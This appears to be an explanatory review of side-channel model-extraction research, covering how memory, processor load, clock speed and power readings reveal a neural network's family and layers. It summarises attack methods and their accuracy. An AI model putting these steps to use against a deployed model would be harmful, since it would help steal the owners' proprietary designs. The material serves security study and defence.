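# Inferring a Neural Network's Architecture from RAM and CPU Usage, and Whether Obfuscation Prevents It

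## Why does a running neural network reveal anything through memory and processor use?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a series of steps called layers. Its architecture is the types, order and sizes of those layers and the connections between them. Its weights are the numbers the layers use in their calculations. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, and the weights normally stay fixed after that. Inference means running the trained network on a new input. Most phones and cameras use neural networks only for inference.

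Companies increasingly run networks on such devices instead of on a server. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons (less delay, better availability, no private data sent to the cloud) but points out that the model then sits on hardware belonging to people its owner may not trust. The owner can encrypt the model's file, or obfuscate the model, which means rewriting it so that its structure or weights are hard to read while its outputs stay the same. But the device still needs memory and processor time to run the model. The operating system tracks how much of each is used, and other programs can often read those figures.

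A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs rather than through its output. Examples in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, include execution time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Researchers developed side-channel attacks in the 1990s to extract cryptographic keys from devices such as smart cards, and applied them to neural networks much later. The better-known way to copy a model is to send it many queries and train a substitute on the answers, but a side-channel attacker may never see any answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the query method at length.

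An architecture is worth hiding partly because it cost money to find. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) counts network design, along with data collection and tuning, among the expenses that make a model valuable, and cites estimates of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4. Knowing the architecture also helps with further attacks. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) altered images slightly so that a classifier would give a particular wrong answer, working out the alterations on substitute networks they had built. This worked 14.6 to 25.5% of the time without knowledge of the architecture, and 75.9% of the time when they built the substitutes from the architecture they had extracted. Many apps, however, run a public design such as ResNet, a widely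 used family of image classifiers, so an attacker can learn only which design the app uses.

### What fills the memory

During inference the device's memory holds the weights, the intermediate results and the software that runs the network.

A program usually keeps a model's weights in memory from when it loads the model until it closes. Activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, have to stay in memory only until the last layer that uses them has run. *DFIT* (Alam, Hossain and Ahmed, 2026) applied this rule to fifteen models compiled for the Edge TPU, a small accelerator chip from Google, and found that weight memory and activation memory vary independently. DeepLab-v3, which labels every pixel of an image, has 2.26 MiB of weights and needs 7.57 MiB for activations at its peak. Inception-v4, an image classifier, needs only 2.13 MiB for activations, but the chip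 has to stream in 36 MiB of its weights. Two models that need similar total memory can therefore differ greatly in how much of it stays constant and how much changes as the model runs.

The software consists of a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, its mathematical libraries and, if the machine has a graphics processor (GPU), the code that drives it. It takes up memory before any weights load, and for a small network it can be by far the largest of the three items. An outside observer therefore typically sees an inference program's memory use climb while the software starts, step up while the weights load, fluctuate while the input passes through the layers, and fall when the program ends.

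### One layer in numbers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The input is a stack of grids called channels. A colour photograph has three, and layers deep in a network may have hundreds. Each output channel has its own kernel, which reaches through all the input channels at once. For a kernel of K × K, with C_in input channels, C_out output channels and an output of height H and width W:

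- weights = K × K × C_in × C_out
- output values = H × W × C_out
- multiply-adds = H × W × C_out × K × K × C_in

Multiplying the numbers of weights and output values in a convolutional layer by the number of bytes per value gives the memory they take up. The number of multiplications is the number of weights times H × W, the number of output positions, because the layer uses every weight once at each position.

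A 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels with a 56×56 output has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights (plus 128 added constants, too few to matter). At 4 bytes each, the weights occupy about 0.29 MB. The output has 56 × 56 × 128 = 401,408 values, which occupy about 1.6 MB. Each value requires 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 multiply-adds, or about 231 million for the whole output. A processor that performs 10 billion multiply-adds a second takes about 23 milliseconds to compute it.

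A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, has nearly the opposite profile. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 16.8 million weights, which take 67 MB, but it needs only 16.8 million multiply-adds and its output takes only 16 kB. So the ratio of storage to arithmetic indicates a layer's type.

Three more steps now follow the example layer. One is pooling, which here keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block and so halves the height and width.

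| Step | Weights | Input and output held in memory | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution, 64 to 128 channels, 56×56 output | 0.29 MB | 2.4 MB | 231 million |
| 3×3 convolution, 128 to 128 channels, 56×56 output | 0.59 MB | 3.2 MB | 462 million |
| 2×2 pooling, 28×28 output | none | 2.0 MB | none |
| 3×3 convolution, 128 to 256 channels, 28×28 output | 1.18 MB | 1.2 MB | 231 million |

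The weights take up a constant 2.1 MB. On top of that, memory use starts at 2.4 MB, rises to 3.2 MB, then falls to 2.0 MB and finally 1.2 MB. On the same imaginary processor, these levels last 23 milliseconds, 46 milliseconds, almost no time, and 23 milliseconds, respectively. A series of such measurements, taken while a model runs, is called a trace. The first and last convolutions require exactly the same amount of arithmetic, because the last one has a quarter of the positions and four times the work at each. This can also happen in real image networks, since designers often double the number of channels when they halve the image's height and width. An attacker could tell the two layers apart by their memory use, 2.4 MB and 1.2 MB on top of the weights, but not by their running times.

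### Why the real curve is less tidy

The table assumes that the framework frees memory as soon as a layer is done with it, but real frameworks often don't. For example, *CBinfer* (2018), a system for analysing video, describes keeping space for just two layers' outputs and alternating between them, so the total stays flat however many layers run. Many frameworks also request memory in large blocks and divide it up internally, so the operating system's measurements reflect the blocks and not the tensors (the arrays of numbers) inside them. The order in which tensors are reserved and released also affects the peak, which changed from 196 MB to 118 MB for the same tensors in an example from *xMem* (2025), which predicts how much GPU memory a training job will need. According to *SOL* (2022), even a compiler that fixes the whole schedule in advance can only estimate the total, because of the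 padding and gaps between blocks.

All this interferes more with measuring a network's architecture than with recognizing a model the attacker has seen before. The same model on the same software tends to make the same requests in the same order, so an attacker who has recorded that pattern once doesn't need to know which layer caused each rise in usage.

Processor load is the percentage of time in which a core was not idle, and a heavy layer can push it close to 100% whatever the layer's dimensions. How long the load stays high, how many cores share it and when it dips vary more. Duration carries information about the layers. Matrix multiplication, which most software uses to execute convolutions and fully connected layers, accounts for most of the arithmetic and running time, as Qaiss and colleagues note. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used the link between a layer's running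 time and its multiply-adds to rule out implausible candidates. That link is loose, because the processor may spend most of a fully connected layer's running time waiting for its 67 MB of weights to arrive, and on a device with a GPU the main processor spends part of the run preparing work and waiting for results.

The input can also alter a trace. Most image classifiers receive every image at one fixed size, so they do the same work each time. Some newer models that handle both images and text split each image into tiles, and the number of tiles depends on the image's shape. Hadad and Guri (2026) found in *Shape and Substance* that square images took about 2.3 times as long as elongated ones, a large enough difference to tell the two apart every time. With such a model, a longer run may be due to a different image rather than a different architecture.

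### Who can read the figures

System-wide usage is the total across all programs on a device. On Linux, the operating system beneath Android and most small AI boards, a file described in the Linux manual's *proc_meminfo(5)* reports free and used memory for the entire system. NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a GPU, include a tool that, according to NVIDIA's *Tegrastats Utility* page, prints the RAM in use, the load on each processor core (estimated from idle time), and the share of time the GPU was active.

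Those readings are coarse. The tool reports memory in whole megabytes and by default prints one line per second. The four steps in the table take less than a tenth of a second and change memory use by 2 MB, so at the default setting they would happen between two printed lines. A user can set a shorter interval, but the tool still reports whole megabytes, and the weights in the example layer take up only 0.29 MB. The total also changes whenever another program reserves or frees memory.

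Per-program readings remove that last problem because they cover only the network's own process. Whether an attacker can get them depends on the system. According to *proc(5)* in the Linux manual, every user can access the directories holding these readings by default, but an administrator can restrict users to those of their own processes. Many systems block such access, which is why Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) used only totals in *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*.

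How much RAM use reveals also depends on the hardware. On a Jetson board, the CPU and GPU share one memory, so total RAM use includes the memory the network uses on the GPU. A desktop graphics card has its own memory, so the computer's RAM figure would leave out most of a model running on the card.

Readings also differ in how much permission they require. Any ordinary program can generally read total memory use and processor load. Hadad and Guri took their timings from the logs of the software running the model, but they argue that an attacker without special rights could see the same large differences in processor load or elapsed time. Hardware performance counters, which count events inside the processor such as failed look-ups in its fast cache memory, give more detail, but Linux has a setting that blocks ordinary programs from reading them. Attacks that put a probe on the circuit board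 require physical possession of the device. Still, readings that need no special rights can be informative. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used GPU power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user to extract details of the layers and attention heads of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Four levels of success

Claims that an attack "steals the architecture" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep four levels apart.

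At the lowest level, the attacker learns the model family, for example that the device is running some version of ResNet. Fingerprinting does this by matching a trace to an entry in a list of known models or families. The attacker needs example traces of everything on the list, normally recorded on the same kind of device, and cannot identify a design that isn't on it.

The second level is the layer sequence, meaning which types of layer run and in what order. The third is the layer dimensions, such as the channels and kernel sizes in the formulas above, and a full copy also needs the connections between layers. Recovering the layers and their dimensions without choosing from a list of known models is reconstruction. In principle it is a matter of solving equations. Hu and colleagues use the standard relation for a convolution:

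output height = ⌊(input height + 2 × padding − kernel size) ÷ stride⌋ + 1

Padding is the border of zeros added around the input, stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. This equation alone doesn't determine the kernel size, because with suitable padding and a stride of 1, kernels of 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 all turn a 56-row input into a 56-row output. For a layer from 64 to 128 channels, however, they need about 26, 231 and 642 million multiply-adds, so even a rough timing of that layer would identify the right kernel. Measuring each layer separately is difficult, and a system-wide total doesn't provide those measurements directly.

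The fourth level is the weights, and memory and processor use reveal almost nothing about them. Multiplying by 0.3 takes the same space and time as multiplying by 0.7, so two copies of one architecture trained on different photographs should leave practically the same trace, unless the software skips zeros. Attackers who want weights measure power draw or electromagnetic emissions instead, but recovering weights that way is also hard. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free power measurements, who needed 5,000 traces to copy an eight-layer network closely enough to match its accuracy. For ResNet-18, a small model by current standards, 200,000 traces were not enough, whereas fewer than ten were enough to recover an AES cipher's key. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, concludes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel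 recovers weights predictably at the scale of modern models, and adds that weights are useless to an attacker who lacks the architecture.

For the second level there is a standard score, the layer error rate (LER). Hu and colleagues took it over from speech recognition, where it is the "label error rate", and *NeuroUnlock* (2022) uses it for obfuscated networks:

LER = edit distance between predicted and true sequence ÷ length of the true sequence

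The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose the true network is convolution, ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), pooling, fully connected. If the attacker predicts convolution, ReLU, convolution, fully connected, one substitution corrects the prediction and the LER is 1/4, or 0.25. If the attacker misses the pooling layer and adds an extra layer after the convolution, the correction takes two edits and the LER is 0.5. A perfect prediction scores 0. The LER can exceed 1, since a ten-layer guess for this network needs at least six deletions and so scores at least 1.5. The score ignores dimensions and connections, so an attacker who mistook every 128-channel layer for a 64-channel one could still score 0.

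## How accurately can RAM, CPU and GPU readings identify a model?

Researchers identified web pages from memory use before anyone tried the same thing with neural networks. In *Memento* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov ran an ordinary program, without special rights, beside a web browser. The program read one figure over and over: the memory the browser was using, which Linux and Android then showed to every user by default. For each web page, they stored the sizes that occurred while it loaded and how often each one occurred. They compared two such records with the Jaccard index, which divides what the records have in common by everything that appears in either:

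similarity = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for records with no sizes in common to 1 for identical records. If a new record was similar enough to a stored one, the program reported the stored record's page. Otherwise it reported no match.

Jana and Shmatikov tested their attack on the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites. Depending on the browser, 30 to 50% of pages were distinguishable, meaning that repeat visits looked alike and visits to other pages looked different. The attack recognized a quarter of the distinguishable pages on every visit, with no false matches. In Chrome, the share of distinguishable pages fell from 48% among 20,000 pages to 43% among 100,000. The attack failed against a browser written in Java, whose memory manager handles most requests without involving the operating system.

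All this relied on the browser's own memory figure. Jana and Shmatikov expected system-wide totals to be much coarser and noisier, though perhaps still usable. Apple's iOS offered only totals, and in 2018 another group used its system-wide memory and network figures to identify apps. Patwari and colleagues applied that approach to neural networks in 2022, and their study still seems to be the most detailed test of what RAM, CPU and GPU readings reveal about a model.

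### How the experiment worked

Patwari and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows what kind of board the victim uses and can buy one. The attacker runs well-known networks on that board, records a trace of each run and trains a classifier to tell the traces apart. The attacker then gets an ordinary program onto the victim's board, through a malicious app or a remote login, and records the same kind of trace there. This doesn't require administrator rights, physical access or any of the network's outputs. But the program has to run on the device itself, so, as *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) points out, the method doesn't work against a cloud service, whose customers see only its responses.

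The main experiment used a Jetson Nano, a board with four processor cores, a small GPU and 4 GB of memory. The targets were eight families of image classifier from the 2010s: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, Inception, SqueezeNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Some families have several variants, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which share a basic design but have 18 and 152 layers. Patwari and colleagues chose twelve variants and recorded 400 runs per family, or 3,200 in all. They trained their classifier on four fifths of these runs and tested it on the other 640.

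In each run, a short PyTorch program loaded a photograph, copied a network and its weights to the GPU, classified the photograph and stopped. Meanwhile, NVIDIA's monitoring tool recorded total RAM use, GPU load and the load on each CPU core. The researchers set the tool to take a reading every millisecond, but it took one about every 1.6 milliseconds, roughly 600 times as often as at the default setting. They ignored the temperature readings because heat from one run lingered into the next.

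The classifier needed traces of equal length, so Patwari and colleagues kept the middle eight seconds of each run, about 5,000 readings per signal. Accuracy was much lower with less than three seconds and levelled off at seven or eight. The arithmetic for a single photograph should take up only a small part of that window, so the classifier probably learned much of what it did from the loading of software and weights, although the experiment doesn't separate the stages.

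They then rescaled every trace to run from 0 to 1:

scaled reading = (reading − lowest reading) ÷ (highest reading − lowest reading)

This removes the varying amount of memory that the operating system was already using and keeps the shape of the trace. The scaled trace still contains some information about the model's size. Suppose a board starts at 1,200 MB, the software adds 1,000 MB and the weights add 50 MB. If the window includes both steps, the scaled trace reaches 0.95 once the software has loaded and 1 once the weights have. With 500 MB of weights, the first step would reach only 0.67. A board that started at 1,500 MB would produce the same scaled traces.

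Patwari and colleagues classified the traces with time-series forests, building one for each signal and combining the results. A time-series forest summarizes many stretches of a trace by figures such as their average and slope, then feeds the summaries to many decision trees (200 here), which vote on the answer.

### Known networks and unseen variants

With all three signals, the classifier picked the right family for 99% of the 640 test traces. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. RAM alone gave 98.3%, GPU load alone 94.2% and CPU load alone 89.2%. Every combination that included RAM scored between 98 and 99%, so CPU and GPU load added almost nothing.

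The 99% accuracy came from an easy test, because the classifier had already seen each network hundreds of times. The test traces came from the same twelve networks as the training traces, running in the same program on the same kind of board. A developer may well use a variant that the attacker never recorded. To test this, Patwari and colleagues collected another 500 traces from eight variants missing from the training data, such as VGG-16 when the classifier had trained on VGG-11 and VGG-19. Accuracy was 87.2% with all the signals, 89.8% with RAM and CPU, and lowest with GPU load alone.

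The gap between 87.2 and 89.8% is 13 traces out of 500, too few to read much into. The 500 traces came from only eight networks. In a family with two unseen variants, each supplied 50 traces, so consistently misclassifying one of them would lower accuracy by ten percentage points. Most of the unseen variants, such as VGG-16, fall between two that the classifier had trained on. The result is therefore good evidence that variants within a family leave similar traces, but weaker evidence that the classifier would recognize a design that a developer had changed in some new way.

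The errors were uneven across architectures. With RAM alone, the classifier mistook many DenseNet traces for AlexNet or Inception. Adding CPU load corrected some of these mistakes, and most of the remaining ones confused DenseNet with Inception, which has a similar memory curve. When the classifier labelled a trace DenseNet, it was nearly always right.

### Why RAM works best on these boards

On a Jetson board, the RAM total includes the GPU's memory use because the CPU and GPU share one memory. Patwari and colleagues also found that memory use was steadier than CPU load. A program needs roughly the same amount of memory each time it runs, while the load on a core depends on where the operating system places the work, what is in the cache and how fast the clock is running. When they switched off the board's high-performance mode, the memory curves kept their shape and mainly stretched over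 a longer time.

They also cite a 2018 comparison of image networks, in which total memory use rose linearly with the memory needed for the weights. Their classifier couldn't use that relationship directly, because rescaling discards absolute size. It could still use how large the weights were relative to everything else the program loaded, as in the example of 50 and 500 MB.

All three boards in the study share memory in this way, so the results don't carry over to a desktop computer with a separate graphics card. There, the weights usually pass through main memory only briefly, so an attacker would have to read the card's own memory usage. Readings from the card do carry information about its workload. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard readings from NVIDIA cards, including memory in use, to tell model training from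 other work with 98.2% accuracy, though this is much easier than telling ResNet from DenseNet.

More machines now share memory between the processor, GPU and other accelerators, as the Jetson does. Hadad and Guri point to this trend and argue that moving a computation to an accelerator in such a machine still leaves it exposed to side channels.

### Other boards, other software and smaller images

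Patwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two faster boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2, keeping 4.5 seconds of each trace because the programs finished sooner. These were the accuracies:

| Signals | Xavier NX, known variants | Xavier NX, unseen variants | TX2, known variants | TX2, unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.5% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| RAM | 98.6% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
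| GPU | 94.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| CPU | 83.2% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| RAM and GPU | 98.9% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| RAM and CPU | 98.2% | 77.4% | 97.9% | 94.0% |

The pattern of results is the same on every board for known variants, but much less consistent for unseen ones. On the Xavier NX, adding CPU load to RAM and GPU readings lowered accuracy on unseen variants from 86.6 to 79.8%, while on the TX2 it raised accuracy from 93.4 to 95.6%. The types of error also differed. With RAM alone, the Xavier NX classifier mistook unseen DenseNets for ResNets, while on the TX2 most errors involved ResNets. An attacker can't tell in advance which signals will generalize best on a given board, though RAM plus one other signal was a reasonable choice on all three.

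The researchers also trained a classifier on traces from TensorFlow, the main alternative to PyTorch at the time. It scored 99.1% on known variants and 94.0% on unseen ones. This test was smaller, with only four families, partly because the larger models needed more memory than the Nano has. The 94.0% is also doubtful, because DenseNet-201 appears in both the training list and the published list of unseen variants. And because the classifier was trained on TensorFlow traces, the test didn't measure how well an attack would work if the victim used a different framework from the one the attacker had recorded.

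The test with CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten categories, comes closer to that situation. Developers often take a network trained on a large public image collection and adapt it to their own task by replacing the last layer and keeping most of the weights. Patwari and colleagues adapted their networks to CIFAR-10 this way, then ran the original classifier on the new traces without retraining it. The classifier's accuracy fell to 71.7% on the known variants.

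Part of the reason may be that the images shrank from 224×224 to 32×32 pixels, which leaves 49 times fewer positions. By the formulas for a convolutional layer, the activations shrink in proportion while the convolution weights stay the same size, so the memory curve changes shape even though the architecture has hardly changed. Much of the loss came from AlexNet, because the classifier got every AlexNet trace wrong. On the unseen variants, which don't include AlexNet, accuracy was 82.4%, higher than on the known variants and only about five points below the original result. Patwari and colleagues suggest that an attacker could guess the size of the victim's images and record matching traces, but they didn't try it.

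### A second program on the board

In the tests described so far, the network ran alone on the board. This is realistic for a camera that does one job all day. Running alone matters a great deal for system-wide readings, because they include every program's usage.

To test how much interference from another program matters, the researchers ran a second program that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted a text with AES, a standard cipher. They tried texts of three sizes and used a classifier trained on all the signals, but only on traces recorded without interference.

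| Text the second program encrypted | Known variants | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 87.2% |
| 10 MB | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| 50 MB | 42.6% | 38.6% |
| 100 MB | 16.9% | 21.4% |

At 100 MB the classifier did little better than guessing. At 50 MB it could still recognize AlexNet and VGG, two of the largest networks in the set, presumably because their memory use is much larger than the disturbance.

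Patwari and colleagues consider the 100 MB case unlikely in practice, because a program that demanding would slow the network down and a developer would avoid running the two together. That is fair for a dedicated camera but less convincing for a phone or a general-purpose computer. 100 MB is about 2.4% of the Nano's memory, and a web browser can easily reserve and release more than that in a few seconds. Only memory use that changes during the recording causes interference, because rescaling removes any constant amount.

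The results also come from an attacker who did not adapt. Such an attacker could record training traces with other programs running, or discard disturbed traces and wait until the interference stops. Patwari and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them. The encryption program repeats the same pattern, so a classifier might well learn to ignore it, though irregular activity would be harder to ignore.

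Per-program figures avoid most of this problem. When Jana and Shmatikov ran their attack on web pages beside a program that used 36% of the processor's time, recognition improved slightly. The extra load slowed the browser more than it slowed the attacker's program, which could then take more readings per page.

### A closed list and a matching device

The classifier always outputs one of its eight families, so if the victim runs a model from a ninth, the attacker gets a wrong name without any warning. Jana and Shmatikov's matching method could report that nothing on the list was similar enough, but in exchange it missed many true matches. Patwari and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They argue that developers mostly reuse popular public designs, which makes a closed list more realistic. But eight families is a very short list, and the web-page results suggest that accuracy would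 decline as it grew.

The attacker must also record traces on a similar device. The procedure worked on three boards, with new training data for each, but Patwari and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained on one board on another. A classifier trained on the Nano couldn't have worked on the Xavier NX without changes, because the Nano traces contain four cores and the Xavier NX had only two switched on.

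Memory patterns can depend much more on the software than on the machine. Jana and Shmatikov loaded saved copies of 20 web pages on ten computers with different processors and between 2 and 16 GB of memory, all running the same version of Linux, and the memory records for each page were identical. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested the opposite case, the same hardware with different software, though with another signal. On an NVIDIA chip that moves data automatically between CPU memory and GPU memory, it measured how long these moves took while someone else's program was running. Within one machine, the delays identified which of 20 language models was running about 94% of the time. A classifier was then trained on traces from one cloud provider and tested on another provider's machine, which had the same chip but different versions of the GPU driver and libraries.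 Accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% for guessing. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the second test used a different classifier and different features. Those features described the burst of activity when a model loads, which fits the suspicion that loading matters a lot in the Jetson traces too.

### What the family name is worth to an attacker

Patwari and colleagues tested one way an attacker could use the name of a model's family, whose designs are public. They tried the same attack as Hu and colleagues, in which the attacker uses substitute networks to alter images so that they fool the victim's network. They made the alterations with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a very small change to an image that will alter a network's answer.

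The victim was a DenseNet-121 that classified about 83% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the substitutes were three DenseNets, its accuracy on the altered images fell to 28%. With seven other sets of substitutes, it fell only to between 51 and 64%. One of those seven sets was a mixture that included the victim's exact architecture, and accuracy was still 54%. The attacker therefore does much better by concentrating on the victim's family than by including its architecture in a mixture, and this requires knowing the family.

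This experiment assumes that the fingerprinting has succeeded. If the attacker mistook a DenseNet for a ResNet, as the Xavier NX classifier did with unseen variants, the substitutes would be ResNets and the victim would keep 61% accuracy, no better for the attacker than most of the random mixtures. The benefit therefore depends on the weaker results for unseen variants and disturbed traces at least as much as on the 99%. The experiment also tested only one victim network.

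### Experiments since 2022

*LLM-FIN* (2024) comes closest to a repetition, applying the method to language models on small devices. Using memory patterns alone, it reports over 95% accuracy in assigning known models to their families, as well as success with models that were not in the training data. This extends the evidence to language models, which are transformers and differ in structure and memory use from the image classifiers of the 2010s. A transformer stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed so far, so its memory use can grow with the length of a conversation as well as with the size of the model. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used traces from a small Google model to estimate how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

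In 2025 and 2026 researchers mostly turned to other signals. Chaudhuri and colleagues identified transformer families from a GPU's power draw and temperature with over 89% accuracy on average, even when several programs were running at once. The temperature readings that Patwari and colleagues had discarded were therefore usable, at least in combination with power. Processors sometimes carry out memory operations in a different order from the one in the program, and how often they do so depends on how heavily other programs are using the memory. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) counted these changes of order to distinguish five image networks on Arm, Intel-type and Apple chips. AlexNet and a small MobileNet were easy to recognize on every device, while VGG-16 was harder on all but the Intel-type processor.

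Motta (2026) ran a program on the same graphics card as the victim model and measured how much the two slowed each other down. The test covered 30 models in five categories on three NVIDIA cards, with the classifier retrained for each card. Results were reported as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 when there are no errors. The F1 score for identifying a model's category exceeded 0.90. Scores for identifying individual models ranged from 0.96 for those with distinctive architectures to 0.63 for those that resembled one another. Similar architectures had also caused errors on the Nano, in the case of DenseNet and Inception.

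None of these newer attacks uses total RAM and processor load, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the earlier work with those totals. Phones are the most obvious gap, because nobody appears to have published a test of whether total RAM and CPU use can identify a model running on one. Phones run language models and share memory between processor and GPU, and *A Survey* (2025), a review of security for language models on mobile devices, lists power use, memory access and running time among the channels that could leak information from them. But phones also run many programs at once, and the Jetson classifier did worst under that condition.

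## Can such signals recover the layers themselves?

Patwari and colleagues' classifier could only assign a network to one of the eight families it was trained on. To copy a design that doesn't belong to a known family, an attacker has to reconstruct it layer by layer. Total memory use and processor load rarely contain enough information for that, because quite different layers can have the same effect on the totals.

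### Two layers that are hard to tell apart

The 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels in the earlier example can be compared with a 1×1 convolution from 576 to 128 channels that also has a 56×56 output.

| | 3×3, 64 to 128 channels | 1×1, 576 to 128 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Output values | 401,408 | 401,408 |
| Multiply-adds | 231 million | 231 million |
| Input values | 200,704 | 1,806,336 |

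The first three rows match because each output value takes 576 multiply-adds in either layer (3 × 3 × 64 = 576). Only the inputs differ, occupying 0.8 MB and 7.2 MB at 4 bytes per value.

Even this difference can nearly disappear when software executes the convolution as a matrix multiplication. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) describe the usual method, which copies the values beneath the kernel at each position into one column of a new matrix. For the 3×3 layer, this matrix has 576 rows and 3,136 columns, one for each output position, and takes up 7.2 MB. The input of the 1×1 layer already has that shape and needs no copy. The 3×3 layer uses 9.6 MB for its input, the copy and its output, while the 1×1 layer uses 8.8 MB. A tool that reports whole megabytes, like NVIDIA's, might not show the difference.

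The total time for several layers hides more than their separate times. The three convolutions in the earlier example took 23, 46 and 23 milliseconds on the imaginary processor, or 92 in total. Four layers like the first would take the same total time.

Reconstruction therefore needs readings that separate one operator from the next. An operator is a single step that the hardware executes, and it doesn't always correspond to one layer. Li, He and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurObfuscator* that compilers often fuse a convolution with the addition and ReLU that follow it, because one combined step runs faster than three separate ones. Researchers have picked out operators using signals that range from timing measurements to readings from a probe on the circuit board.

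### Total running time

An attacker can time a network's replies without special access. In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) used the total running time to estimate how many layers a network has. Their attacker gets the same kind of processor the victim uses, times many networks of known depth on it, and fits a model that predicts depth from time.

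Duddu and colleagues did this with 100 networks on a server processor. Their best model explained 86% of the variation in depth, with a typical error of about two layers. They then tested it on three image classifiers with 9, 11 and 13 layers, and it estimated 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8. They count all three as correct because they rounded up, but rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers for the second network.

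Running time is only a loose guide to depth because it also depends on layer width. In a sample of the timings, one variant of VGG-16 took 0.86 seconds, while one variant of the deeper VGG-19 took 0.55. Input size also matters. AlexNet took 0.29 seconds on small grey images of digits and 0.37 on slightly larger colour photographs.

The attack inferred only the number of layers from running time. To choose the rest of the design, a program proposed 50 architectures of that depth, trained each one to imitate the victim's answers, and kept the most accurate. The resulting substitutes came within five percentage points of the victims' accuracy, but the search did not recover the original designs. The smallest victim used only 3×3 kernels, had three pooling layers and contained 309,290 weights. Its substitute mixed 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, had none of those pooling layers and contained 535,114 weights.

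### Processor frequency and power

Modern processors change their clock speed depending on their power use, which depends on the work they are doing. An ordinary program can read the clock speed about a thousand times a second. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reconstructed networks running on a CPU from these readings and, separately, from those of the energy meter built into Intel processors. Linux had already restricted the energy meter to administrators, but they found that programs in a Docker container, an isolated environment for running software, could still read it. They reported this in July 2023, and Docker's security team prepared a fix.

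The attack has two stages. A neural network first labels every reading with the type of layer that was running, which cuts the trace into one segment per layer. Other networks then estimate each layer's dimensions from its segment. Kernel size and stride take only a few common values, so the networks simply choose among them. The number of output channels varies much more, so Gao and colleagues estimate the layer's multiply-adds instead and work backwards. For a single image:

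C_out = multiply-adds ÷ (H × W × K × K × C_in)

For the example layer, this is 231 million ÷ (56 × 56 × 3 × 3 × 64) = 128. If the estimate of the multiply-adds were 10% too high, the answer would be 141. Gao and colleagues round to the nearest power of two, which gives 128 again. The number of input channels comes from the preceding layer. These rules also distinguish the two layers that looked alike, since 576 is not a power of two. But the attacker would get wrong answers if the designer had chosen unusual numbers.

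Gao and colleagues trained the attack on 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others with 2 to 152 layers. They scored the layer sequences by edit distance, as in the LER, but reported accuracy instead of error. Accuracy was 99.75% with the energy meter and 99.04% with clock speed, from one recorded run per test. For layer dimensions, the average F1 score with the energy meter was 99.6%.

These results come from favourable conditions. The victim processed 64 to 256 images at once, so an average layer lasted about a second and produced about a thousand readings. With a single photograph, the 23-millisecond layer in the example would produce 23 readings, and the pooling layer after it perhaps none. The test networks were also generated in the same way as the training networks, either as variants of VGG and ResNet or as random designs.

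Changing the processor or running other programs lowered accuracy by very different amounts. On a different Intel processor, sequence accuracy fell to 59.8%, but retraining on traces of only 100 architectures from that processor raised it to 97.6%. A web server running alongside the victim lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 94.8%, and a program that deliberately kept the processor and memory busy lowered it to 46.7%. Gao and colleagues expect that an attacker could offset some of this noise by recording several runs. With the web server running, combining three runs raised accuracy to 96.9%.

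Clock speed is the closest of these signals to the readings Patwari and colleagues used, since it also describes the processor rather than one program, and any program can read it. The attack that used it succeeded because clock speed changed with the type of work and there were many readings per layer, whereas processor load can stay near 100% throughout. A poor result from a coarse signal may also reflect the method used to analyse it. Gao and colleagues applied a method that others had designed for magnetic readings, taken at least 47,000 times a second, to their own slower energy traces. When both methods learned from 500 architectures, the older one reached 54% and theirs reached 96%. They say their method should work on any signal recorded over time, but they didn't test it on RAM totals or processor load.

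### Sharing memory or a graphics processor

Programs that use the same hardware slow each other down. An attacker's program can repeatedly time one small task, and the delays show how heavily the victim is using the shared hardware.

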